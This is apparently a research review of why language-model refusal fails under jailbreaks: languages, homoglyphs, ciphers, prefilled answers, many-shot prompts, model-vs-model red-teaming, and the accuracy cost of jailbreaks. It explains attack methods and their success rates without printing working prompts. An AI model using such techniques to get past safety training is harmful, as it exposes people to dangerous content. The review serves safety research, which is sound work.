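θ is how safe the model is overall, and δ is how far it departs from that in a given language. β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English. γ is the difficulty that the language adds to every request, and τ is the extra difficulty of one particular request in that language, which Zhang, Patel and colleagues call the cross-lingual safety gap. α measures how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

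In a hypothetical case with α = 1, θ = 2, δ = 0 and β = 0.5, the model responds safely in English 82% of the time. If another language adds γ = 0.3 and the particular request adds τ = 1.2, that rate falls to 50%. Most of the drop comes from the request rather than from the language as a whole.

Some results fit the expected pattern. In Javanese, 44% of requests were harder to handle safely than their English difficulty and the general effect of the language would predict. The figure was 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps clustered in physical crimes such as theft. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though bad translations caused some extreme cases, including one that changed hot-wiring a car to warming it.

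Contrary to this pattern, 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 configurations of Grok. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Poor comprehension doesn't explain this, because a check found misunderstanding in 2.2% of Grok's responses, and after correction English was still 6 to 9 percentage points worse than the low-resource languages. The reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second set of requests. However, many configurations are the same model at different sampling settings, so these are not 22 independent cases.

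Smaller comparisons also give mixed results. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) reports that jailbreaks succeeded more often in English (27.8%) than in Mexican Spanish (22.6%), but openly visual attacks succeeded more often in Spanish. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), machine-translated conversations drew fewer harmful responses in isiXhosa and isiZulu, which could reflect poor comprehension.

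The amount of text in a language is therefore a poor guide to where refusal will fail. This doesn't refute mismatched generalization, because outsiders don't know how much safety data each company used in each language. The statistical method is also limited in what it can separate, because Zhang, Patel and colleagues estimated both γ and τ from whether responses were safe. Neither directly measures how well a model understood the language.

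### Harmless requests in the same disguise

A model that refuses harmful requests in an unusual form may be responding to the form rather than the harm. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested this on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, in plain text and with letters swapped for look-alikes (homoglyphs). The models decoded the swapped text 88% to 98% of the time.

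| Model | Plain text: harmful refused | Plain text: harmless refused | Homoglyphs: harmful refused | Homoglyphs: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

The four models look almost equally safe when judged only on disguised harmful requests. But under the disguise, Llama refused harmless requests just as often as harmful ones, while Qwen still distinguished between them fairly well. Llama's result is what we would expect if it failed to recognize the harm, but also if its internal activity distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones and it refused everything in that format anyway. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried to find the cause in the models' internal activity, but withdrew that part of the work.

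The swapped letters were only part of the cause. Prompts of this kind usually wrap the text in a statement that it is encoded and a request that the model work with it. When the researchers put ordinary text inside that wrapper, they found that the wrapper caused the loss of discrimination in two of the four models, and the letters caused it in a third.

They also tracked refusals through the stages of one published training recipe. The difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text, and from 20 to 46 points when the requests were disguised. Both gained about 25 points, so the disguised form stayed about 35 points behind. Unless the recipe included such disguises, its training carried over to an unfamiliar form but did not close the gap.

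### Signals inside the model

Researchers can study open models more directly by looking at their internals. At each layer, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers. Researchers often average these lists over two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. The further a new prompt lies along this direction, the more strongly the model represents whatever distinguishes the two sets.

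*HARC* (2026) compares a direction for harmfulness with a direction for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The two directions diverge in some layers, especially the late layers in Llama, and the same structure appears in five model families. When the directions are nearly at right angles, an input can activate the harmfulness direction without activating the refusal direction, and *HARC* hypothesizes that some jailbreaks exploit this. Aziz and colleagues take a similar view of low-resource languages, where they describe the failures as failures of action rather than representation.

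Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, found one way a jailbreak could break the link. They divided the computation of five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters into many thousands of components called features. About 99% of these are inactive on any given prompt. In each model, they picked 50 features that were more active on refused prompts than on harmless ones and switched them off one at a time. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of these 50 features turned at least one refusal into compliance when switched off. Switching off the most influential feature did so in 82.5% of trials.

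Swain and Dutta then had another model reword refused requests, for example as fiction or technical documentation, until the target model answered. Among the features that mattered most by their measure, activity fell by up to 80%, while inhibition from other features rose two- to fourfold. The request still pushed many of these features to activate, but the new framing activated others that suppressed them. In Qwen3-8B, however, only six of the ten features they examined became less active as inhibition rose, and the other four became more active.

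A further experiment tested whether the inhibiting features cause the model to comply. The researchers left refused prompts unchanged and multiplied the activity of these features by eight. The model complied in 29% of cases, compared with 5% when the researchers boosted randomly chosen features. Restoring one suppressed feature on a jailbroken prompt seldom brought the refusal back, which suggests that refusal depends on several features at once.

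These results suggest that the model detects the harm but fails to connect it to refusal, rather than missing the harm, because the reworded request still activates the features that refusal depends on. The results come from small models and readable English, so ciphers and rare languages may work differently. They are also consistent with gaps in the safety data. If that data contained few harmful requests framed as fiction, training had little chance to stop story-related features from suppressing the ones needed for refusal.

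### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at the answer instead of the request. The probability that a model gives harmful answer h to request x is the probability of the first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Safety training can make a harmful response very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. If training does only this, an attacker who gets past that token meets no further resistance.

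Qi and colleagues found that safety-trained Llama-2 and Gemma models differed from the pretrained versions mainly in the probabilities of the first few tokens. A refusal at the start was enough to make even a pretrained model look safe. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its answers with an apology and a refusal. When they instead began the safety-trained version's answers with five tokens of a harmful response, the attack succeeded 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57.0%.

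More data helped here too. The researchers built 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal, and fine-tuned the model on these along with harmless conversations. The success rate of attacks that supply a harmful opening fell to between 2.8% and 4.5%. The training also helped against an attack that instead appends a computer-optimised string to the request, reducing its success rate from 36.5% to 18.4%.

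Ordinary safety data is unlikely to contain answers that turn into refusals halfway through, because people don't naturally write them. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to fill the gap, since a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening to penalise. Shallow refusal is therefore also partly a coverage gap, but the data lacked refusals at later points in an answer rather than unusual forms of request.

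Competing objectives also play a part. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), blocking a model's attention to the supplied opening cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The model had no safety training, so the opening works mostly through ordinary text continuation, whether or not there is a refusal to overcome.

Shallow refusal may help explain why encoding the request in Base64 worked much better when the reply was encoded too. It cannot by itself explain the past-tense attack, which does not constrain how the model begins its answer. Something about the question must make the model less likely to open with a refusal.

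### Weaknesses that similar models share

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, make the most direct case against coverage as the whole story. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts (33 techniques applied to 313 harmful requests) on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and sampled ten responses to each. They also measured how alike the models represent harmless text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that a model represents most similarly. Two models are alike to the extent that they agree on these neighbours:

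similarity = (neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in either model)

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Jailbreaks also transferred between some dissimilar models, but no highly similar pair had weak transfer.

Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more similar. In three experiments, they trained a "student" model to imitate another model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained the student on 5,120 of its own refusals to preserve its safety training. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three experiments, strong jailbreaks against the student became more likely to work on the model it had imitated, even though the student's training included none of that model's responses to harmful requests.

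They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in the models' representations, not merely safety training that fails to generalize. The evidence shows that representations matter, but not that coverage is unimportant, because models that represent text alike and learned to refuse from similar plain-English examples would probably miss the same unfamiliar forms. The student's extra refusals also complicate the result. If those refusals made the student harder to jailbreak, only stronger jailbreaks would still work on it, and those might work better on any model.

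Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest how the two explanations could fit together. Models trained mostly on English seem to map other languages onto similar internal representations, so refusals learned in English carry over. The past and present tenses need distinct representations, so refusals learned in one may not carry over to the other. On this view, refusal extends from the examples in the safety data to other inputs that the model represents similarly. They did not test the idea, and the results for Javanese and Swahili suggest that refusal carries over between languages only in part.

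### Experiments that can tell them apart

Attack success rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because each predicts that some attacks will succeed. To test whether a model fails to detect harm or detects it without refusing, a researcher could train a classifier on the model's internal activity for harmful and harmless requests in plain English, then apply it to both kinds of request in the unfamiliar form. If the classifier still separates them, the model has detected the harm. The test needs harmless requests in the unfamiliar form because the classifier might otherwise be responding only to the form itself.

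To test for shallow refusal, a researcher keeps the request the same and changes only the opening of the answer. Retraining a model on Base64 refusals would test for narrow coverage and also provide evidence about flawed representations. If the model still fails on Base64 requests after this training, and no conflicting instruction explains the failure, more data of that kind is not the remedy. The researcher also has to count refusals of harmless requests, which rose sharply in the past-tense experiment.

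No single explanation is likely to cover every jailbreak. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes, small classifiers that predicted whether an attempt would succeed from the internal activity of five open models. For methods included in their training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. For a method left out of training, their mean accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing.

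Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different internal mechanisms. Because some jailbreak methods succeed far more often than others, their probes might have learned to identify the method rather than what causes the model to comply. But when the researchers used the probes to alter a model's internal activity, its compliance changed in the predicted direction, so the probes had detected at least some of the causes.

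Zhang, Patel and colleagues, however, found that models which refuse one kind of harm tend to refuse the others, and they infer that these refusals largely share a mechanism. The two findings are compatible, because different attacks could disable the same mechanism in different ways.

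## How new abilities create new ways around refusal

Disguising a request helps an attacker only if the model can read the disguise, so a newer model can be vulnerable where an older one was not. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) argued from experiments with invented codes that more capable models will have new and greater vulnerabilities. The general claim is that any new ability may be one that safety training does not cover.

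A form of request t enters the coverage gap when the model's ability in that form, A(t), rises while its refusal rate for harmful requests in that form, R(t), stays low. The abilities that have this effect let people make requests or receive answers in forms that earlier models couldn't handle. Learning more chemistry, by contrast, can make a model's answers more dangerous, but it doesn't give attackers a new way to ask.

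Suppose the bookshop replaces its chatbot with a newer model that can read mirror writing, but reuses its old refusal examples, which are all in ordinary text. A customer writes a request in mirror writing, asking for a murderer's name. Each reply is either garbled, a refusal, or an answer. The old chatbot garbled nearly every reply and the new one garbles few, so the new one must refuse more often, answer more often, or both. With Base64, both refusals and answers increased between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and refusals accounted for about two-thirds of the drop in garbled replies.

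### Ciphers and taught codes

Several teams compared weaker and stronger models in 2024. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote 50 harmful requests in various codes and recorded how often each of four models fully decoded them.

| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
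| Leetspeak | 92% | 92% | 72% | 6% |
| Base64 | 100% | 86% | 78% | 0% |
| ROT13 | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Letters of each word reversed | 94% | 8% | 14% | 2% |

Only GPT-4o could also decode text with two layers of encoding, and the second layer raised the attack success rate against it from 40% to 78%. Such abilities soon become common. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) ran a quick test with one short message and found that even fast models that skip lengthy reasoning could read ROT13.

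A model can give a harmful answer to an encoded request without fully decoding it. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 66% of the requests with reversed letters, though it fully decoded only 8% of them. Handa and colleagues read some of the replies and found that models could infer a sentence's meaning from the parts they had decoded.

Poor comprehension also limited the success of the text attacks that Broomfield and colleagues later reported. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) had labelled by hand whether the model understood each request, and GPT-3.5 often did not. Counting only the attempts the models understood raised the success rate from 21.0% to 28.7% for single-message attacks and from 24.1% to 36.1% for multi-message attacks.

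Huang and colleagues taught models invented codes in the prompt and varied the codes' difficulty. Weaker models refused harmful requests in easy codes and produced incoherent text in hard ones, so the attack worked best with codes of medium difficulty. Gemini models were an exception, as the attack kept working better on them as the codes became easier. Within a model family, the attack reached its highest success rate against the most capable model.

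That comparison used 35 requests and six attempts at each. On a larger set of 320 requests, with 20 to 40 attempts at each, success followed model capability less closely. The attack succeeded on 86.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it succeeded more often on the smaller Claude 3 Haiku (82.1%) than on Claude 3 Opus (78.1%). It also succeeded more often on GPT-4o mini (64.1%) than on GPT-4o (59.1%). So even when an attack depends on an ability that weak models lack, it may not work more often on every stronger model.

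Huang and colleagues doubt that mismatched generalization explains their results. Like Shida and colleagues, they suggest that the model is overloaded, in this case by translating to and from the code. The two explanations have different implications for better models. If overload is the cause, a model that becomes proficient in a code should start refusing harmful requests written in it, and attackers will need a harder code. If narrow refusal training is the cause, the gap should remain until developers add refusals in that code to the training or refusal carries over from other training.

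The Claude results somewhat favor the overload explanation, since the codes that worked best on Opus and Sonnet were harder than those that worked best on Haiku. But the best code for GPT-4o was no harder than the best for GPT-4o mini. Harder codes also look less like English, so difficulty and unfamiliarity increase together in these experiments.

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports an attack that produces only gibberish on models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 but works on some newer ones.

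### Learning from examples in a long prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. Given a dozen English words with their Welsh translations, a model will probably translate a thirteenth. It can pick up a habit of complying in the same way.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a way around refusal that uses prompts containing up to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The attack failed on Claude 2.0 with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. It requires a model that can learn from examples in its prompt and accept very long prompts. During 2023, the longest prompts that publicly available models could take grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million.

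The attack strengthens with the number of examples, n, according to a power law:

−E[log P] = C · n^(−α) + K

P is the probability of a particular harmful response, and E is the average over requests. The left side falls as harmful responses become more likely. C sets the starting point, α measures how fast the model learns from the examples, and K is a floor. Anil and colleagues found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a larger α, so they needed fewer examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same kind of power law for Llama 3.1 8B.

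Ordinary safety training made the harmful responses less likely at the start but did not reduce α. If K is zero in the formula and safety training doubles C, an attacker must multiply the number of examples by 2^(1/α) to restore the old probability. That means four times as many examples if α is 0.5, but only twice as many if α is 1. The same safety training therefore gives less protection in a model that learns faster from examples.

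Narrow coverage only partly explains why this attack works. The invented exchanges can be in plain English, and the model's tendency to continue a pattern competes with its training to refuse, which makes this a case of competing objectives too. Anil and colleagues also trained models on examples of the attack paired with harmless responses, but long enough prompts still worked. Changing the format of the exchanges, however, seemed to make the attack stronger, and they suggest this may be because the new formats were out-of-distribution for the safety training.

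Length can affect refusal even without such examples. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, often with software tools, by padding their prompts with 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of other text. Padding to the same length made some models refuse more often and others less often, so a refusal rate measured on short prompts is a poor guide to the rate on long ones.

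Tool use may create a separate gap in refusal. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) cites studies in which agents complied with harmful requests that the same models refused in chat. The agents may have complied because safety training consists mostly of single chat exchanges, as in Beam's reinforcement learning. But the studies did not establish which part of an agent's prompt weakens refusal.

### The jailbreak tax

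An attacker who gets past refusal may still get a bad answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a formula:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

Baseline accuracy is the model's score on the questions before it is trained to refuse them. Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answers under the jailbreak, so refusals do not count as errors. If baseline accuracy is 80% and jailbroken accuracy is 60%, the tax is 25%.

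Grading harmful answers takes expertise, and testing the instructions could be dangerous. Nikolić and colleagues avoided these problems by training models to refuse mathematics and biology questions with known answers, then jailbreaking them. Some of the eight attacks barely reduced accuracy, including the one that uses many examples, while others reduced it by up to 92%. For most attacks, the loss of accuracy was similarly high on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and it did not rise as the mathematics got harder.

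In 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested five Claude models and reached different conclusions about both capability and the type of task. They applied 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers, to harmless multiple-choice questions from five scientific test sets. Of these jailbreaks, 19 relied on ciphers. They also ran the strongest model, Opus 4.6, at maximum thinking effort, which lets it reason at length before answering. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting for the answer and kept the best score, as an attacker would. They chose the baseline score in the same way.

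| Questions (accuracy without → with a jailbreak) | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 83.3% → 68.5% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (knowledge relevant to biological weapons) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 88.5% → 82.4% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 63.8% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 68.5% → 64.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
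| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |
| Mean relative loss | 33.1% | 11.8% | 7.7% |

CloningScenarios accounts for most of the loss that remains in Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. The model's mean loss on the other four sets is 3.5%. Even with a jailbreak, it scored higher on every set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Better decoding explains much of the trend. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models on GPQA Diamond and found that success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.793, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced performance only slightly in any model more capable than Haiku.

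The loss also grew with the number of tokens a jailbreak added to the prompt (a rank correlation of 0.69). The probability the model assigned to the text made no significant difference. Ciphers seem to hinder a model more by adding text to process than by making the text strange.

The choice of attacks may explain why Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from capability. In the attacks that reduced performance most, another model rewrites the prompt, which can distort the question or surround it with distracting material. A more capable target may not handle such prompts much better. Most of the jailbreaks in the later experiment were ciphers, which a more capable model can decode. That experiment also used newer models, and neither team tested which difference mattered.

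Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on test sets that required more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each set required by comparing models' accuracy with and without reasoning before the answer. Reasoning added 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 1 point on WMDP Bio. Averaged over the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. The researchers call the pattern suggestive because they had only five test sets, which also differ in other ways. They suspect that handling the jailbreak and reasoning about the question use the same limited capacity, which resembles the overload explanation for weakened refusal.

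The loss was larger still in a preliminary test on agents. A version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training attempted 30 biology tasks under each of nine jailbreaks. Its score fell by 40.0% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the question sets. The loss ranged from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the jailbreak. The agent often switched from the cipher to plain text, which a monitor would have noticed, so 40% is not a good estimate of the loss from a carefully adapted attack.

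### An accidental protection

A high jailbreak tax protects people even when refusal fails, because the attacker gets an unreliable answer. This protection is a side effect of the model's difficulty with the disguised request, so it can disappear when the model improves, even if the safeguards don't change.

When a jailbreak lowers a model's accuracy, the effect is large for projects that need many correct answers. Suppose a project has ten steps, errors are independent, and one undetected error ruins the result. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting all ten steps right. If a jailbreak takes away 33.1% of the model's accuracy, as with Haiku 4.5, the chance falls to 0.6%. If it takes away 7.7%, as with Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the chance falls to 16%. Real attackers can check some answers and try again, so the loss of accuracy may protect less than this example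 suggests.

Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on the tax in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. They would let developers count poor answers as reducing the risk only where somebody has tested that combination of model, jailbreak and task.

Their experiment measured how well models answer harmless questions through jailbreaks, which is closer to A(t) than to R(t). It did not measure how often the models would refuse harmful requests in the same forms. Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. However, the one that best evaded them, found by an automated search, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy at maximum thinking by only 2%.

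### Counting the forms

Abilities can also be combined. Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, lists 20 reversible ways to transform text, including Base64 and Morse code. An attacker who uses each at most once, in ordered chains of up to three, has this many forms to choose from:

20 + (20 × 19) + (20 × 19 × 18) = 20 + 380 + 6,840 = 7,240

Some orders make no sense, but Huang found thousands of valid chains of two or three transformations after excluding them. The count grows quickly because a new transformation can join the old ones at any point in a chain. A twenty-first transformation would add 1,181 forms. Olmo 3 Instruct had about 110,000 safety prompts for supervised fine-tuning. If its developers had spread them evenly over the 7,240 forms, leaving none for plain English, each form would have had about 15.

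An obvious objection is that a model can't decode many of these forms. If it can undo only some of the 20 transformations, but can handle any chain of those, the count is much lower:

| Transformations the model can undo | Forms it can read |
|---|---|
| 5 | 85 |
| 10 | 820 |
| 15 | 2,955 |
| 20 | 7,240 |

These figures overstate how many forms a model can read, because errors build up along a chain. If the errors are independent, a model that undoes each step correctly 90% of the time will get through three steps 73% of the time. At 50% per step, it will succeed only 13% of the time. Huang found that a single chain chosen at random seldom worked as an attack. But these errors protect the model only by accident, as the jailbreak tax does. In the table, a model that can undo 20 transformations instead of 10 can read almost nine times as many forms.

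A more serious objection is that refusal may carry over from one form of a request to another. GPT-4o decoded every Base64 request that Handa and colleagues gave it but answered only 10% of them. The researchers believe developers had added common codes to the safety training, though they could not see the data. GPT-4o may instead have learned to treat a harmful request in Base64 like the same request in English. A model that did this for every code would need no separate refusal examples for the 7,240 forms.

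Some training methods might encourage this. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* describes teaching a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. If the model first decodes a request into plain English, it could then apply the rules to it. This would not always be enough, since o1-preview often noted the potential harm in past-tense questions and answered them anyway.

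How much the number of forms matters depends on whether failures in different forms are independent. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering a harmful request in any given form, and an attacker tries 100 forms. If the failures are independent, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If the model either answers the request in every form or refuses it in every form, the chance is still 1%. Real models probably fall between these extremes.

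Developers could also block many forms of a request at once by training a model to refuse anything in an unfamiliar code, but the model would then refuse harmless requests too. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) describes models that refuse before they have worked out what the task is. Filters outside the model can also block harmless messages. When Sweigart sent Opus 4.6 a coded message asking it only to call him by a name if it could read the text, the system's safety filters flagged the message and paused the chat.

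## Whether more capable models are harder to jailbreak

A new ability can open a way around refusal, but it can also help a model recognize the purpose of a disguised request. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings, with attacks written mostly in ordinary language. The more capable models were better attackers and also harder to jailbreak.

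### Models attacking models

The attackers were 22 open models. Safety-trained models usually refuse to help jailbreak another model, so the researchers first removed the attackers' refusals by fine-tuning on about 1,500 harmful examples. The 29 targets kept their safety training and ranged from small open models to closed reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. The researchers measured the capability of both attackers and targets by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from engineering to law.

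The attackers used four methods. In PAIR and TAP, the attacker sends a prompt, reads the reply and a judge's feedback, and tries to improve the prompt. Crescendo works toward the harmful request over several messages, and PAP rewrites the request using a list of persuasion strategies. An attacker had about 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. For each pair of models, the researchers kept the success rate of the best method.

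An attacker model's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Success correlated more strongly with scores on the social-science parts of the test, such as psychology, than with scores on the science and engineering parts. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers draw on insight into people, but the correlation is weak evidence for that because a model that does well in one subject tends to do well in all of them.

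The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached 62%, the strongest attacker's score, and quickly once the target's score was higher. With four models excluded, the target's score explained 83% of the variation in this rate.

### The capability-gap curve

These results suggest that success depends on the difference in ability between attacker and target. Panfilov and colleagues measured both ability and success on the logit scale:

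logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, going from 95% to 98% counts for much more than going from 50% to 53%, because it removes more than half of the remaining errors. The capability gap is the attacker's score minus the target's, both in logits:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

They fitted a separate line for each target. The median line was

logit(success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

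They used the formula to forecast how human red-teamers will fare against future models, assuming that a person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. Against a target with the same score, the gap is 0, so the logit of success is −0.79, or a 31% probability. If the target scores 95%, the two scores are 2.18 and 2.94 in logits, so the gap is about −0.77. The formula then gives 1.73 × (−0.77) − 0.79 = −2.12, or about 11%.

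| Target's score | Predicted success of an attacker scoring 89.8% |
|---|---|
| 62% | 89% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

The percentages are the shares of harmful requests that the model answered after about 25 attempts at each, not the chance of success per attempt. For each unit the gap shrinks, the odds of success fall by a factor of 5.6.

Two checks support the general shape of the curve. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 models closely predicted the results for closed reasoning models. The researchers also repeated one attack method with a second set of harmful requests. Success rates were higher, but they still rose with the attacker's ability and followed a similar curve.

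The forecast for humans is less certain because it relies on an assumed score of 89.8%, and no attacker in the experiment scored above 62%. The formula may not hold for much stronger attackers, even when the gap is the same.

The closed models also faced fewer attacks. To save money, Panfilov and colleagues did not use Crescendo or PAP on them, and used TAP only with the most capable attackers. PAIR and TAP worked better overall, but Crescendo and PAP often did better against the most resistant targets, so the missing attacks may explain some of the closed models' apparent resistance. The capability scores may not be fully comparable either. The researchers tested the open models without letting them reason before answering, but took the closed models' scores from published results. If the closed models were allowed to reason, their scores would overstate their lead over the attackers.

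### What the curve leaves out

The four attack methods mostly try to persuade the target, whereas an attack in Base64 depends on an ability that only stronger models have. Wei and colleagues found a similar split between role-play and encoded requests when they compared GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The curve is good evidence about persuasion, but it can't show that a more capable model is safer against attacks that use its new abilities.

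New attack methods can also change the curve even when the models stay the same. TAP, the most successful of the four methods overall, kept working at larger capability gaps than the others. A person can reuse a trick learned on one request in the next, which these automated attackers did not do. Panfilov and colleagues note that a weak model trained specifically to jailbreak others might do better than expected from its general score, although such models have so far transferred poorly to newer targets.

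Attackers can also use better models. Suppose a company runs the same chatbot, which scores 90%, for two years. At first, the best publicly available attacker scores 85%, and the formula predicts success on 17% of harmful requests. Then someone releases an open model that scores 95%, and the predicted rate rises to 62%. To bring it back to 17%, the company would need a chatbot that scores almost 97%. The formula therefore predicts lasting safety only for a target that remains more capable than its attackers, and Panfilov and colleagues advise companies to retest deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears.

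The four models they left out of the fit show how much safety work can matter. Three versions of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted. Llama 2 was known for refusing even some harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B appears to have been trained on examples of attacks, which is called adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend again, so some of the older, less capable models in this family were harder to jailbreak.

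Safety work could also explain part of the trend among the other models. Newer models are usually more capable, and their developers have had longer to improve safety training. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use for safety work, so Panfilov and colleagues could not separate the effect of that work from the effect of capability.

### Changing size while keeping the training similar

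Giving models of different sizes the same training can get closer to separating the two. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion. Most of their tests used models fine-tuned to sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. An attack added a short string of computer-chosen tokens to the text and succeeded if the model then misclassified an example it had previously got right.

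Larger models that had not been trained against attacks were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack worked almost every time on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. But on spam, it worked more often on a model with 6.7 billion parameters than on one with 124 million. When the task was to say which of two words was longer, size made no clear difference.

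The researchers also attacked safety-trained Qwen2.5 chat models with harmful requests, and each larger model resisted better than the one before. They think this is because larger models learn more from each safety example, as happened in the next experiment.

In that experiment, Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model, added the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of pooled and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, but more computing power overall because each round used more.

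Attackers can spend more computing power too, by searching longer for a string that works. To compare the two sides, the researchers estimated how much attack compute, A, it takes to reach a 2% success rate after a given amount of defensive training, D. On a logarithmic plot the relationship is roughly a straight line, which corresponds to

A ∝ D^s

where s is the slope. For every model size they studied, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, a developer who quadrupled the training would only force the attacker to double the search. At a fixed model size, then, the attacker gains when both sides increase their spending at the same rate.

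The whole line shifted in the defender's favour as models grew larger. If that continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more resources than defending it. But this is an extrapolation from classifiers much smaller than today's leading models. The main attack also used the model's internal calculations, which attackers can't see in a closed model, and the comparison leaves out other defences, such as separate filters.

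In a further test relevant to mismatched generalization, Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models against attack strings at the end of a text, then moved the strings elsewhere. When the string came 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected. In this test, greater size helped the training generalize to a small change in the attack but not to a large one.

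### Results from deployed models

Tests of the systems that companies offer to the public measure the combined effect of capability, safety training and any filters.

In December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from two years of testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

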